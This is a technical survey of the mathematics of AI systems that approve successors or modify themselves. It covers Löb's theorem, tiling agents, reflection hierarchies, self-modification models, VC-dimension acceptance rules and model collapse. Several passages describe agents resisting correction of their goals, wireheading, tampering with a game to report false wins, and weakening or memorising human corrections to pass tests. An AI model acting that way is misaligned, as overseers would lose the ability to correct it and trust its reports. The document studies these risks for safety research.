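If φ is "0 = 1", then □φ → φ means that T is consistent. The theorem then implies that only an inconsistent T can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

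*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, an online post, describes a toy model in which the obstacle makes a gate too lax instead of too strict. A program X must answer whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts another program Y as its successor. X wins if it and every program in every chain of successors starting from it say yes to chocolate. If X accepts Y only when Peano arithmetic proves that Y wins, X wins but refuses an exact copy of itself.

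Suppose X instead accepts Y whenever PA proves "if X wins, then Y wins". X now accepts its copy, but also every other program. Let ψ be the quoted sentence. If PA proves ψ, then X accepts Y, so X can win only if Y wins, which is what ψ states. PA can formalize this reasoning, so it proves □ψ → ψ. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves ψ for every Y. X therefore accepts even programs that refuse chocolate, so it loses.

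### A supply of trust that runs out

A theory can prove that a weaker one is consistent. For example, let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let each Tₖ₊₁ be Tₖ plus the axiom "Tₖ is consistent".

If Tₖ is consistent, any claim it proves of the form "no violation ever occurs" is true. Suppose Tₖ proves that a program never steers a robot into a wall, but the program does so at step 5,000. Tₖ can also prove that the collision happens by working through the 5,000 steps, so it is inconsistent. Tₖ₊₁ can prove each step of this argument and has an axiom saying that Tₖ is consistent. It therefore proves that any "never" claim proved by Tₖ is true, which supplies the missing step from "provable" to "true".

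A system that uses T₃ can thus approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The last system can't use this argument to approve any successor that relies on proofs in PA. A chain that starts with Tₙ allows n approvals, each of which uses up one consistency axiom.

Later generations can also prove less. For example, a program might go through every proof in Tₖ and steer the robot into a wall only if it finds a contradiction. This program is safe if Tₖ is consistent. A system that uses Tₖ₊₁ can prove that Tₖ is consistent and approve the program, but its successor, which uses Tₖ, can't.

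Starting with a stronger theory allows more approvals before they run out. A system that uses Tₙ with n equal to a billion gets a billion approvals, and the theory takes hardly more space to write down than T₃. If a system uses the axioms of all the Tₙ together, it can give its first successor any Tₙ, but n has to be finite, so only finitely many approvals remain. Logicians extend the list beyond all the finite theories by numbering them with ordinals, which continue counting past infinity. The approvals still run out, because every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite. For a system with a known maximum lifetime, a large enough n would probably be enough.

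A consistent theory can still prove false claims that something *eventually* happens. For example, PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent, but it proves that a search for a contradiction in PA will eventually succeed. A system therefore needs more than the consistency of its successor's theory to rely on the successor's proof that a pump eventually shuts off.

*Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) uses a scale of increasingly strong conditions. If a system is consistent, any "never" claim it proves is true. If it is *1-consistent*, this also holds for claims such as "every fault is eventually repaired". If it is *2-consistent*, it also holds for claims such as "after every fault, the system eventually reaches a point from which it never fails again".

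### Chains that never end

Some chains don't run out. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, note that there are descending chains of *sound* theories (theories that prove only true statements) in which each proves the next one consistent. All the known examples are artificial. Łełyk and Walsh give the exact theorem, which they credit to Harvey Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay. It has two parts:

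- There is a computable sequence S₀, S₁, S₂, … of sound extensions of PA such that each Sₙ proves the consistency of Sₙ₊₁.
- There is no sequence of consistent extensions of PA, listable by a computer, for which PA proves the single statement "every theory in the sequence proves the consistency of the next".

(In both parts, a computer can also list the axioms of each theory.)

The first part implies that a system using Sₙ can approve a successor using Sₙ₊₁, and that this can continue forever. No generation relies on a false axiom, and each is at least as strong as PA. So for "never" claims, the declining chain occurs with the obvious list of theories, but not with every possible list.

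The second part has a short proof if PA can also show that every theory in the sequence contains PA. Suppose PA proves the single statement, and let U be PA with the additional axiom "some theory in the sequence is consistent". We can then argue within U. Let T be a consistent theory in the sequence. T proves that the next theory is consistent, and therefore that some theory in the sequence is consistent. Since T also contains PA, it proves all the axioms of U, so the consistency of T implies that U is consistent. U therefore proves its own consistency, which makes it inconsistent. It follows that PA proves that no theory in the sequence is consistent, contrary to what we assumed.

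The infinite descent that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed is compatible with this theorem. It uses ZF, a standard set of axioms for set theory that is much stronger than PA. Each Sₙ contains PA and, for every sentence φ, the axiom

if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then (if Sₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ).

For any particular n, Sₙ can prove that n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, and therefore that whatever Sₙ₊₁ proves is true. PA can't prove that no n encodes such a proof, because that would prove ZF consistent. So the chain descends at every step, but PA can't prove that it always does.

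Łełyk and Walsh reproduce a very similar chain by Albert Visser and prove that its theories are consistent. In Visser's version, Sₙ states that whatever Sₙ₊₁ proves is true, unless a number up to n encodes a contradiction in ZF. If one does, Sₙ is just a weak theory of arithmetic. If the first such number were 1,000, the chain would reach this weak theory after 1,000 steps, and S₀ would be consistent. The same argument works for any number and can be carried out in ZF, so ZF proves that if ZF is inconsistent, S₀ is consistent. Equivalently, ZF proves that if S₀ is inconsistent, ZF is consistent. Now suppose S₀ were inconsistent. ZF could verify the contradiction and would then prove its own consistency, which it can't do if it is consistent. So S₀ is consistent as long as ZF is.

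The drawback of this unlimited trust is that S₀ proves a false theorem, that ZF is inconsistent, by a variant of the argument about U. S₀ implies that the chain is an ordinary countdown from some unknown number, but if ZF is consistent, there is no such number and the countdown never ends.

This doesn't invalidate proofs of "never" claims, since S₀ is consistent. But suppose a program searches for a contradiction in ZF and keeps a pump running until it finds one. S₀ proves that the pump will eventually stop, and a system that relied on this proof would leave the pump running forever.

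A better construction can't avoid this kind of loss. Łełyk and Walsh cite a theorem by Pakhomov and Walsh that if a computer can list an infinite sequence of theories, and each theory proves the next one 2-consistent, then the theories can't all be 2-consistent. A theory that proves its successor right about everything also proves it 2-consistent, so if every theory in the sequence does this, some of them must prove false statements. The table shows which sequences remain possible as each theory proves more about the next.

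| What each theory proves about the next | Is there an infinite chain of theories that really have this property? |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Yes, even with sound theories |
| 1-consistency | Yes |
| 2-consistency | No chain that a computer can list |
| Truth of all claims about every set of whole numbers (Π¹₁ soundness) | No chain at all |

*On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) lists several of these results. Their base theories differ slightly, but all can express claims about what programs do. A system could therefore keep trusting indefinitely claims that a violation never occurs or that a fault is always repaired, but not the recovery claim that requires 2-consistency.

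### Trust for an unknown number of steps

Parametric polymorphism, due to Benya Fallenstein, lets every generation use the same theory. It adds a constant κ to T. The theory specifies only that κ is a whole number, and has this axiom for every statement φ(κ):

if κ > 0 and the theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

A successor's proof that an action is safe for κ steps then lets the incumbent conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. The incumbent acts one step earlier, so its own step brings the total back to κ. It can therefore hold its successor to the same standard it meets itself.

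We can show by induction that the axioms are consistent, provided that the axioms of T are true of the ordinary whole numbers. If κ is 0, the new axiom is trivially true. If all the axioms are true when κ is 4, everything the theory proves is also true when κ is 4. The new axiom is then true when κ is 5, because it requires only that those theorems hold for κ − 1, which is 4. The same step works from any number to the next.

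However, the system can prove safety only for κ steps, and it can't even prove that κ is greater than zero. A person outside the system can conclude that no violation ever occurs. The axioms are true for every value of κ, so a proof of safety for κ steps establishes safety for any number of steps. The system can't draw this conclusion itself, and it isn't clear what κ would mean for a system making plans about the real world.

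The chocolate post uses a similar one-step shift to solve its toy problem. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two if it accepts a successor that refuses, and so on. The program X accepts chocolate, and it accepts a successor Y if PA proves that, for every n, Y can't lose in n steps if X can't. X can't lose in one step, so neither can any successor it accepts. X therefore can't lose in two steps, so neither can its successors, and so on. X also accepts a copy of itself.

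Löb's theorem no longer makes X accept everything. If X accepts a program that loses in n steps, X loses in n + 1 steps, but applying Löb's theorem as before would require X to lose in n steps.

### Requiring only the same restriction

Some readers of the tiling paper objected that a system only needs to check that its successor takes no action without a proof in T that the action is safe, and builds no further successor without the same restriction. They argued that it doesn't need to prove the successor's theorems true. The restriction then carries over to every generation, so anyone who trusts T can conclude by induction that every generation acts safely.

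Wei proposed a rule for the chocolate problem that makes this idea precise. X accepts Y if PA proves that Y always says yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that X would accept. X accepts a copy of itself, and X would have accepted every later program in the chain directly. If PA is sound, they all say yes to chocolate. The Milawa theorem prover handles its own extensions in much the same way.

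Defenders of the tiling research reply that the first system breaks its own rule by building the successor. The rule permits an action only after the system has proved it safe, and building a successor is an action. The system has proved that the successor is restricted, but not that a restricted successor is safe, because proving that again requires the step from "provable" to "true". The designer therefore has to write a separate rule that permits such successors. The designer trusts the first system because it acts only on proofs in T and those proofs are right, but the system can't use the same reason to trust its successor.

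Wei's separate rule can exclude a good successor because it lets the set of acceptable successors shrink but never grow. If a candidate uses ZF instead of PA, it can prove more programs safe and will accept some that X would refuse. X therefore has to reject the candidate, even though most mathematicians would trust ZF.

The objection is right that Löb's theorem doesn't prevent a system from staying safe for an unlimited number of generations. That depends on whether T is sound and each generation keeps the restriction, not on whether the system can prove T sound. But the defenders are right that the system can't justify moving beyond a rule its designer fixed at the start. This is probably a small loss for a robot controller, because a proof that it avoids a wall should need nothing stronger than PA. The loss would be bigger for a system meant to improve its own methods of reasoning.

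*Working through a small tiling result*, a 2025 post, builds the weaker requirement into the definition of a good program. A program is good if it takes the chocolate and accepts a successor only when T proves that the successor is good. Suppose a program X takes the chocolate and accepts a program Y exactly when T proves that Y is good. T can then prove that X is good directly from X's code, so X accepts itself.

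X proves that a proof will exist for every successor, but not that those proofs are right, which someone outside the system has to assume. The method is also brittle, according to the post. X rejects a program that accepts successors when the program finds a proof *that a proof exists*. To approve that program, X would have to show that if T proves "T proves Y good", then T proves Y good, which is the same forbidden step applied to a claim about provability.

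### Approving a successor without predicting it

Another objection is that people who verify programs rarely use arguments of this kind. They show what the program does, for instance that a loop ends because its counter falls by one each time. Scrivens's ball verifier similarly limits how far a controller's path can shift, without analysing why the controller takes that path. A system could restrict itself to successors it can analyse in this way.

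This would work in many cases, but it requires the incumbent to understand the successor's behaviour in some detail. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted their results to cover successors that are smarter than the incumbent. If the incumbent could predict every action of such a successor, it could take those actions itself. The incumbent therefore has to reason about how the successor makes its decisions without knowing what they will be. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this requirement the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and Fallenstein and Nate Soares called such reasoning *Vingean reflection* in a 2015 paper. Similarly, chess programmers can't predict the moves of a program that plays better than they do, but they know that it looks for winning moves.

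Probabilities may offer a way round Löb's theorem. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. The Statistical Gödel Machine avoids the theorem by requiring test results instead of proofs.

Paul Christiano and colleagues (2013) studied systems that assign probabilities to statements about their own probabilities. They proved that there is a coherent assignment P that satisfies a *reflection principle*. For every sentence φ and all numbers a and b,

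if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

So P assigns probability 1 to any true statement that one of its own values lies strictly between two bounds. It can still be wrong about exact values. Let G be the sentence "P(G) < 1". If P(G) were below 1, the principle would give G probability 1, which is a contradiction, so P(G) must be 1, which makes G false. P's error in assigning probability 1 to G is infinitely small, because P also assigns probability 1 to "P(G) > 0.999" and to the same statement with any number of nines. Allowing this error lets the system describe its own probabilities to any desired precision. But Demski and colleagues point out that the framework isn't computationally feasible, and a system that can describe its own probabilities still needs a rule for approving successors.

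A logical inductor, introduced by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues (2016), assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them over time. It is computable, though far too slow to use. If we treat its probabilities as prices at which traders buy and sell bets on the sentences, the defining condition is that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

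One consequence is a form of self-trust. If we tell the inductor that its future self will assign a sentence a probability of 90%, its own probability for that sentence approaches 90% as it runs longer. This is a probabilistic version of the step from "provable" to "true", and Löb's theorem doesn't prevent it.

However, the guarantee applies only in the limit. It allows any finite number of bad predictions and doesn't specify when they end. Demski and colleagues note that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. A system that approved its first successors using such beliefs could make an irreversible mistake long before the guarantee became useful.

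### Agents with no reason to change themselves

Demski and colleagues define trust through preferences instead of proofs. An agent trusts a later decision if it wouldn't prefer to change how that decision is made, given the chance. A set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties trusts its later decisions in this sense.

Many ordinary agents fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth $45 on average. After heads, paying just loses $10, so an agent that reconsiders at that point refuses. Before the toss, it would want to modify itself so that it pays. *Updateless decision theory* (UDT) avoids this by choosing the response the agent would have committed to in advance.

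The simplest theorem covers UDT 1.1, which chooses responses to all possible observations at once. The theorem assumes that utility depends only on how the agent behaves. For any plan that includes self-modification, some plan without it leads to the same behaviour, so self-modification is never strictly better. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that has already settled every response doesn't have to trust any later decision.

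UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time, which is more realistic but can leave the agent at odds with itself. Suppose it has to press a button twice, with no memory of its first choice, and gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red and may end up with $5. The main theorem rules out such traps by assumption. It also assumes that:

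- a self-modification changes exactly one response and can't trigger another self-modification;
- forcing a response through self-modification has the same value as choosing that response anyway;
- the agent knows that it uses UDT 1.0;
- the agent's estimate for "whichever action turns out to be best" is at least as high as its estimate for the best action by name.

Under these assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. As the Vingean principle requires, the agent needs to know how it will choose but not what it will choose. The last assumption is very strong, though. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing which move it is, and consider it almost a violation of the principle.

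*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of online notes, examines what happens if this last assumption is slightly wrong. If the agent undervalues its future best action by up to ε, no self-modification will seem more than ε better to it than leaving itself unchanged. The error is not amplified, but an agent that acts on any gain, however small, could still modify itself. According to the notes, the error has to shrink to zero as the agent learns, and the bound has to hold for all possible self-modifications.

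Demski and colleagues present their theorems as preliminary sketches. They suspect that a modified form of logical induction would allow a more realistic theorem, but an earlier attempt by Martín Soto and Demski in 2023 didn't produce one.

Even a perfect theorem of this kind would leave two gaps in a safety guarantee. An agent that doesn't strictly prefer a change may still be indifferent to it, so it could lose a safety property through changes that leave it no worse off by its own measure. The theorems also apply whatever the agent's utility function is, so an agent that starts with a harmful goal would have no more reason to change itself than one with a good goal.

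## Errors made by a system that chooses its own changes

An agent that sees no advantage in a change to itself has no reason to make it. But a real agent estimates that advantage with limited data and planning time, so its estimate may be wrong. If it then replaces itself with a slightly worse planner, that planner chooses the next change.

### What a perfect planner would change

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) starts with an agent that makes no such errors. At every step, the agent picks an action and the policy that will choose its next action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history of actions and observations. Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies utility k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The most total discounted utility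 it can expect is therefore 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

Suppose the agent plays chess through a text interface and gets utility for winning. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it types the command depends on how it evaluates the future:

- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future by the utility function it will have by then. It types the command, because every future then gets the maximum score.
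- An *ignorant* agent judges by its present utility function but predicts the future as if its present policy would stay in charge. It sees no difference between typing the command and not typing it, so it may do so by accident.
- A *realistic* agent judges by its present utility function and predicts what its modified self would do. It expects that its successor would stop trying to win, so it leaves the command alone.

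Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts chooses actions that are just as good by the original utility function. An optimal policy would not choose a successor that acts worse than the original policy after some possible observation, because that would lower expected utility. The successor is therefore optimal too, and the same argument applies to the one after it. Bill Hibbard had shown only that at least one optimal policy leaves itself unchanged, whereas this theorem covers all optimal policies, however they break ties.

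The theorem assumes that:

- the agent always finds the exact best choice;
- it knows how each self-modification will change its behaviour;
- it gives every observation a probability above zero;
- self-modifications affect utility and observations only through the agent's later actions;
- nobody else modifies the agent.

The Gödel machine needs a proof for every rewrite, while this model simply assumes that the agent calculates correctly.

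"Just as good" also means good according to the agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong. The theorem covers only situations that the agent's choices can lead to. A later policy may act badly in any other situation, which could matter if a hardware fault caused an action the agent hadn't chosen.

If the designers of a realistic agent notice an error in its utility function and want to correct it, the agent will resist. It may also remove useful parts of its own design. For example, designers often make a learning agent occasionally try random actions to discover errors in its model of the world. These trials usually lower its expected utility, so a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop them. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the chess program to make it report false wins.

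### How a small planning error can grow

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps this model but drops the assumption that the agent is perfect. It covers four imperfections: the agent plans imperfectly, has a slightly wrong utility function, has slightly wrong beliefs, or discounts the future too heavily. Only imperfect planning can get worse from one generation to the next.

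An imperfect planner here is an *ε-optimiser*, which at the start expects at most ε less utility than the best possible plan would give. Suppose that by step t its current policy is worse than the original one by an expected amount δ, measured from step t onwards. At step 1, the agent discounts this loss by γ^(t−1), so it counts as only γ^(t−1)·δ. That can't exceed ε, so

δ ≤ ε/γ^(t−1).

The loss also can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), since there is no more utility than that to lose.

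With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the agent starts within 0.01 of a maximum of 100. The permitted loss doubles about every 69 steps, reaching 1.5 at step 500 and the full 100 after about 917 steps. With γ = 0.9, the maximum is 10, and the permitted loss reaches it after about 67 steps. Better planning helps little, since reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 gives an agent with γ = 0.99 only about 458 more steps before the permitted loss reaches the maximum.

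We can think of ε as a limit on the total utility that the agent will ever lose, with later losses counting for less. With γ = 0.99, an agent that loses the same amount at every step can lose only 0.0001 each time, but one that loses nothing for the first 917 steps can lose all its utility at every step afterwards.

Tětek and colleagues use an agent of this second kind to show that the bound is nearly exact. Each of its policies picks the next one on a list. The first 917 policies act perfectly, and all the later ones act as badly as possible. At step 1, the total discounted loss from the later policies is 0.0099, so the agent is an ε-optimiser.

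In the example, the agent's behaviour is perfect for 917 steps and then collapses. The paper describes this as exponential deterioration, which suggests behaviour that gets steadily worse, but it is the weight of the coming collapse that grows exponentially, because the agent is getting closer to it.

The example doesn't require self-modification either. A policy can depend on the whole history, so a single fixed policy could also act perfectly for 917 steps and badly after that. Tětek and colleagues say that an agent without self-modification loses only ε, but this is true only if it has to be within ε of the best plan at *every* step, while the self-modifying agent has to be only at the first. (Their theorem combining all four imperfections assumes this only at the first step in both cases, which isn't enough.) Assuming it at every step is reasonable for a planner that recalculates each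 time and can't replace the code that does so. But then the danger comes from losing a repeated check, rather than from self-modification as such.

By the same theorem, whenever the agent is within ε of the best plan in its *current* situation, its current policy is at most ε worse than the original. If an outside gate tested every successor for this condition when it took over, the permitted loss would stay at 0.01. This remedy, re-certification, would require someone who can tell how good the best plan is.

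The bound is also an average over everything that might happen. Suppose the agent's first observation is an alarm with probability 0.0001, and a wrong response to the alarm loses all later utility. With γ = 0.99, the agent could adopt a successor that always responds wrongly. This would cost 99 if the alarm sounded, but the expected cost is only 0.0099, so the agent would still be an ε-optimiser. (The paper gives a similar example but mixes up the rare observation and the common one.)

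When ε is zero, the bound reduces to the theorem for perfect planners. Tětek and colleagues claim that this theorem holds only with probability one and that the stronger version, which covers every sequence of observations, has counterexamples. A counterexample would need an observation that the agent considers impossible, but the definitions in both papers exclude such observations.

### Why the other three errors don't compound

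An agent that plans perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function judges its successors by that function. A successor with a different goal looks worse to it, so it passes on its own goal, and the thousandth generation has the same error as the first. Wrong beliefs and a wrong discount factor persist in the same way.

The loss may still be large from the start. The table gives the bounds from Tětek and colleagues for some example errors, with γ = 0.99.

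| Imperfection | Example | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect planning | within 0.01 of the best plan at the start | 0.01 at first, rising to 100 out of 100 |
| Wrong utility function | off by up to 0.01 per step | 2 out of 100, at any step |
| Wrong beliefs | probabilities off by up to 0.01 per step | 99.5 out of 100, at any step |
| Too much discounting | γ should be 0.999 | about 867 out of 1,000, at any step |

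With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step in the utility function adds up to at most 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1 over the whole future. The agent may overrate a bad plan by 1 and underrate the best plan by 1, so it can choose the bad plan and lose as much as 2 in utility.

Wrong beliefs can cause much larger losses because their effects accumulate within a single plan. Suppose one action has a 2% risk at each step of losing all future utility, and another has none. An agent that believes both have a 1% risk has no reason to prefer the safe one. If it takes the risky action every time, it loses about two thirds of the utility it could have had.

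The figure for discounting comes from a choice between two futures. In the first, the agent gets full utility for 69 steps and nothing afterwards. In the second, it gets nothing for 69 steps and full utility from then on. With γ = 0.99, the agent values the two almost equally but very slightly prefers the first. Someone with a discount factor of 0.999 would value the first at about 67 and the second at about 933.

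Self-modification can be dangerous for reasons other than bad planning. In this model, the agent picks its successor's policy directly, so it can't have false beliefs about what a rewrite does. An agent that misjudges the effect of a rewrite would count as an imperfect planner, and most real mistakes in self-modification are probably of this kind. Retraining can also change a system's beliefs or goals as a side effect, which the model leaves out.

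### Worst cases and outside correction

The worst-case bound shows that being within 0.01 of the best plan at the start guarantees nothing after about 917 steps. As Tětek and colleagues note, it doesn't show that a typical imperfect agent would do so badly. They suggest studying agents whose errors are random, usually small and occasionally large. The result for such agents might be quite different, because the worst case requires all the error to fall in the distant future.

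An agent that discounts heavily has little reason to care whether its successor works well in a thousand steps, so it might reasonably accept a quick improvement that causes trouble much later. Whether this is a problem depends on why the agent discounts. If people value the future as little as the agent does, they lose at most 0.01 by their own standards. If the designers chose γ = 0.99 only because planning further ahead takes too much computation, they may care a great deal about what happens at step 1,000.

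The model also leaves out outside correction. If people repaired the agent every 100 steps so that it was again within 0.01 of the best plan, the permitted loss would never exceed 0.01/0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.027, however long the agent ran. An agent that plans well enough to foresee the repair should welcome it, because it helps with the agent's own goal. But the agents that Everitt and colleagues describe would resist a correction to the goal itself.

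### When a system outgrows its data

Outside correction works only if the system can still learn from it. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue that a self-modifying system may lose this ability while its everyday behaviour still looks fine. They rely on a condition from their 2025 work, that a learning guarantee survives self-modification only if the models the system can turn itself into have a fixed limit on their capacity.

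The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures the capacity of a family of classifiers. A family *shatters* a set of points if it contains a classifier for every possible way of labelling them "yes" or "no". The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the family shatters. For example, straight lines that divide a plane into a "yes" side and a "no" side can label the three corners of a triangle in all eight ways. They cannot label any four points in all 16 ways, so their VC dimension is three.

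A family that can fit any labels at all learns nothing by fitting the data. This is why the guarantee weakens as capacity grows. By a standard bound, if a family has VC dimension d and we draw m random examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the family has a true error rate within

√( (8/m)·(d·ln(2em/d) + ln(4/δ)) )

of its error rate on the examples. (In this formula, δ is the chance that the bound fails, not a gate's false acceptance rate.) The table shows the result for δ = 5%.

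| VC dimension | 10,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 1.79 | 0.26 |

An error rate can't exceed 1, so an upper bound of 1 or more gives no information. Suppose a system with 10,000 examples starts at a VC dimension of 10, and each generation raises it by one. The bound then reaches 1 at generation 218, even if every change improved the fit to the data.

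If a fixed limit K applies to the combined set of all classifiers the system could ever reach, the bound covers every generation at once. The system then runs a single 5% risk however often it changes itself, so it doesn't need to divide that risk among its changes.

Without a limit on the complexity of the classifiers a system can reach, no amount of data is enough for every case. For any number of examples m, the reachable classifiers can then shatter some set of 2m points. If those points are labeled at random and the m examples are drawn from them, the system sees at most half of the labels and can only guess the rest. On average, it gets at least a quarter of all the points wrong, even though some reachable classifier gets every one right.

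The limit on VC dimension has to apply to all the reachable classifiers together. The first version of the theorem limited the family available at each generation separately, which a revision later corrected. If each generation has only one classifier to choose from, each family has a VC dimension of zero, but over many generations the families together could include a classifier for every possible labelling.

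A system can perform well even when its bound is empty. Modern neural networks often predict well with a VC dimension far larger than the number of training examples. Capacity can also grow without weakening the guarantee if the data grow fast enough. In the table, the bound improves from 0.71 to 0.26 when the VC dimension rises from 100 to 1,000 and the number of examples rises from 10,000 to a million. But no single sample size suffices for all future generations of such a system.

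### A rule with two gates

The same work proposes a rule for accepting changes, called Two-Gate. Let v be the bound from the formula above for a separate set of validation examples, and let τ be the smallest improvement worth having. The system accepts a candidate only if

- its error rate on the validation examples is lower than the incumbent's by at least 2v + τ, and
- the new family of classifiers lies inside a fixed larger family whose VC dimension is at most K.

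Each measured error rate is within v of the true one. Even if the candidate's true error rate is v higher than measured and the incumbent's is v lower, an accepted change still reduces the error rate by at least τ. So with high probability, every accepted change is a real improvement. The same validation examples can be reused for each change because the bound covers the whole larger family, which has to be fixed before anyone looks at the validation results.

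With K = 10 and 10,000 validation examples, v is 0.27, so a candidate would have to lower the error rate by more than 54 percentage points to satisfy this rule. With a million examples, it would need about 6.6 points. Since every accepted change lowers the error rate on the same examples by at least this much, a system that starts with a 30% error rate could then make at most four changes. A sharper bound would allow more, but still a finite number unless the system gets new data. The Statistical Gödel Machine can confirm much smaller improvements because each of its tests compares only two models on fresh examples.

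In one experiment, a system that could increase its capacity without limit ended with a test loss of 0.409, while a system with a cap ended with 0.350. Another experiment capped the total size of the training steps instead, and test performance stayed closer to training performance than without the cap. These results fit the theory but barely test it, because the theorem is about the worst possible data.

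### Staying correctable

Wang and colleagues apply the capacity condition to corrections from people. Suppose a system gets 50 examples of answers it should not have given. If its capacity is small, the easiest way to fit them may be to change how it answers in general. But a system with very large capacity can memorise the 50 cases as exceptions, which would let it pass any test that used them while behaving as before everywhere else.

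A cap on capacity prevents only one kind of failure. Wang and colleagues also describe a system that learns from both task rewards and human corrections, and that edits its own learning rule. If each edit halves the weight on corrections, ten edits reduce it to about a thousandth of its original value. The system may still improve at its task, and its capacity hasn't grown. A system could even become uncorrectable by discarding concepts such as deception or consent because they don't help it earn rewards. This simplification could lower its VC dimension, so the change would pass Two-Gate's capacity check.

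They therefore propose minimum requirements as well as a cap. One is to give the system a small batch of corrections after each change and measure how far its behaviour moves, including on cases outside the batch. Another is to reserve some trainable parameters for future corrections, so that ordinary training can't use them up. In the paper's small synthetic study, corrections lost much of their effect while visible performance hardly changed, but the researchers don't claim to have shown this in deployed systems. They also give no bound on how much responsiveness a system may lose per generation, so for now these are tests to repeat after every change, and passing doesn't guarantee that the next generation will pass.

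## Information lost when a system retrains on its own outputs

A system that retrains only on the outputs of its earlier versions gets no outside information, such as human corrections. It draws a sample from the current model, fits the next model to that sample, and repeats. The models can get worse even if nobody proposes a bad change, because a finite sample never represents the current model exactly and the next model can't recover what the sample left out.

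*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) is the best-known work on this problem, which is called *model collapse*. It reported that indiscriminate training on generated content causes irreversible defects. In its experiments, each generation's data replaced the previous generation's. Later work confirmed that models collapse under this condition, but the outcome changes if the system keeps its old data, adds real data or filters what it generates.

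### A bell curve that narrows

Suppose the model is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and each generation fits a new curve to M samples from the last one. The standard method, maximum likelihood, chooses the curve that makes the sample most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean x̄. This is slightly too small on average, because

Σ(x − x̄)² = Σ(x − μ)² − M(x̄ − μ)².

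The first term on the right averages Mσ² and the second averages σ². Dividing the difference by M gives an expected variance of (1 − 1/M)σ². With M = 100, the expected variance after 100 generations is 0.99^100 of the original, or about 37%.

A typical run keeps less variance than this average, which is raised by a few runs that happen to keep a lot. The median run keeps only about 13%. The mean also drifts, because each generation centres its curve on x̄ instead of μ. These shifts eventually add up to a root-mean-square distance of one original standard deviation, so the model ends up as a narrow curve centred away from the original mean.

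Dividing by M − 1 instead of M removes the bias in the variance estimate and keeps the expected variance constant. But Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability one. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but equal percentage gains and losses don't cancel. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original value. With 100 samples per generation, the variance in the median run falls to about 36% of its starting value after 100 generations. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes the same degeneration when the true mean is known, so the maximum likelihood estimate of the variance is already unbiased.

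Collapse can be very slow, however. Suresh and colleagues show that after k generations, the chance that the standard deviation still exceeds a fraction ε of its original value is at most

(1/ε)·e^(−k/(4M − 1)).

After about 2,100 generations of 100 samples each, the standard deviation has at least a 95% chance of being below a tenth of its original value. With a million samples per generation, the same bound requires 21 million generations.

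### Rare behaviour disappears first

Suppose the variance has fallen to 37% of its original value and the mean hasn't moved. The share of outputs within one original standard deviation of the mean rises from 68% to 90%, which may look like an improvement. But the share more than three original standard deviations away falls from about 1 in 370 to about 1 in 1.4 million.

Suresh and colleagues also study a model that learns only how often each word occurs. If a sample doesn't contain a word, the next model gives it a probability of zero, so the word can never return. A fairly rare word that occurred λ times in the original data survives k generations with a probability of about 1 − e^(−λg), where g lies between 1/k and 3/k. For 100 generations, g is about 0.0195. A word that occurred once then has a 2% chance of surviving, compared with 18% for ten occurrences and 86% for 100.

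This matters for a guarantee about rare inputs. Suppose a certificate covers a controller's response to a fault that occurs in one of every 10,000 situations, and each generation trains on 10,000 situations generated by its predecessor. The first generated set has a 37% chance of containing no example of the fault. Under the word model, no later set would contain one either, so nothing in the training would preserve the right response. Even if the controller then responded wrongly to every fault, its average score would fall by only 0.01 percentage points. To re-certify the response, someone would need a separate collection of fault cases.

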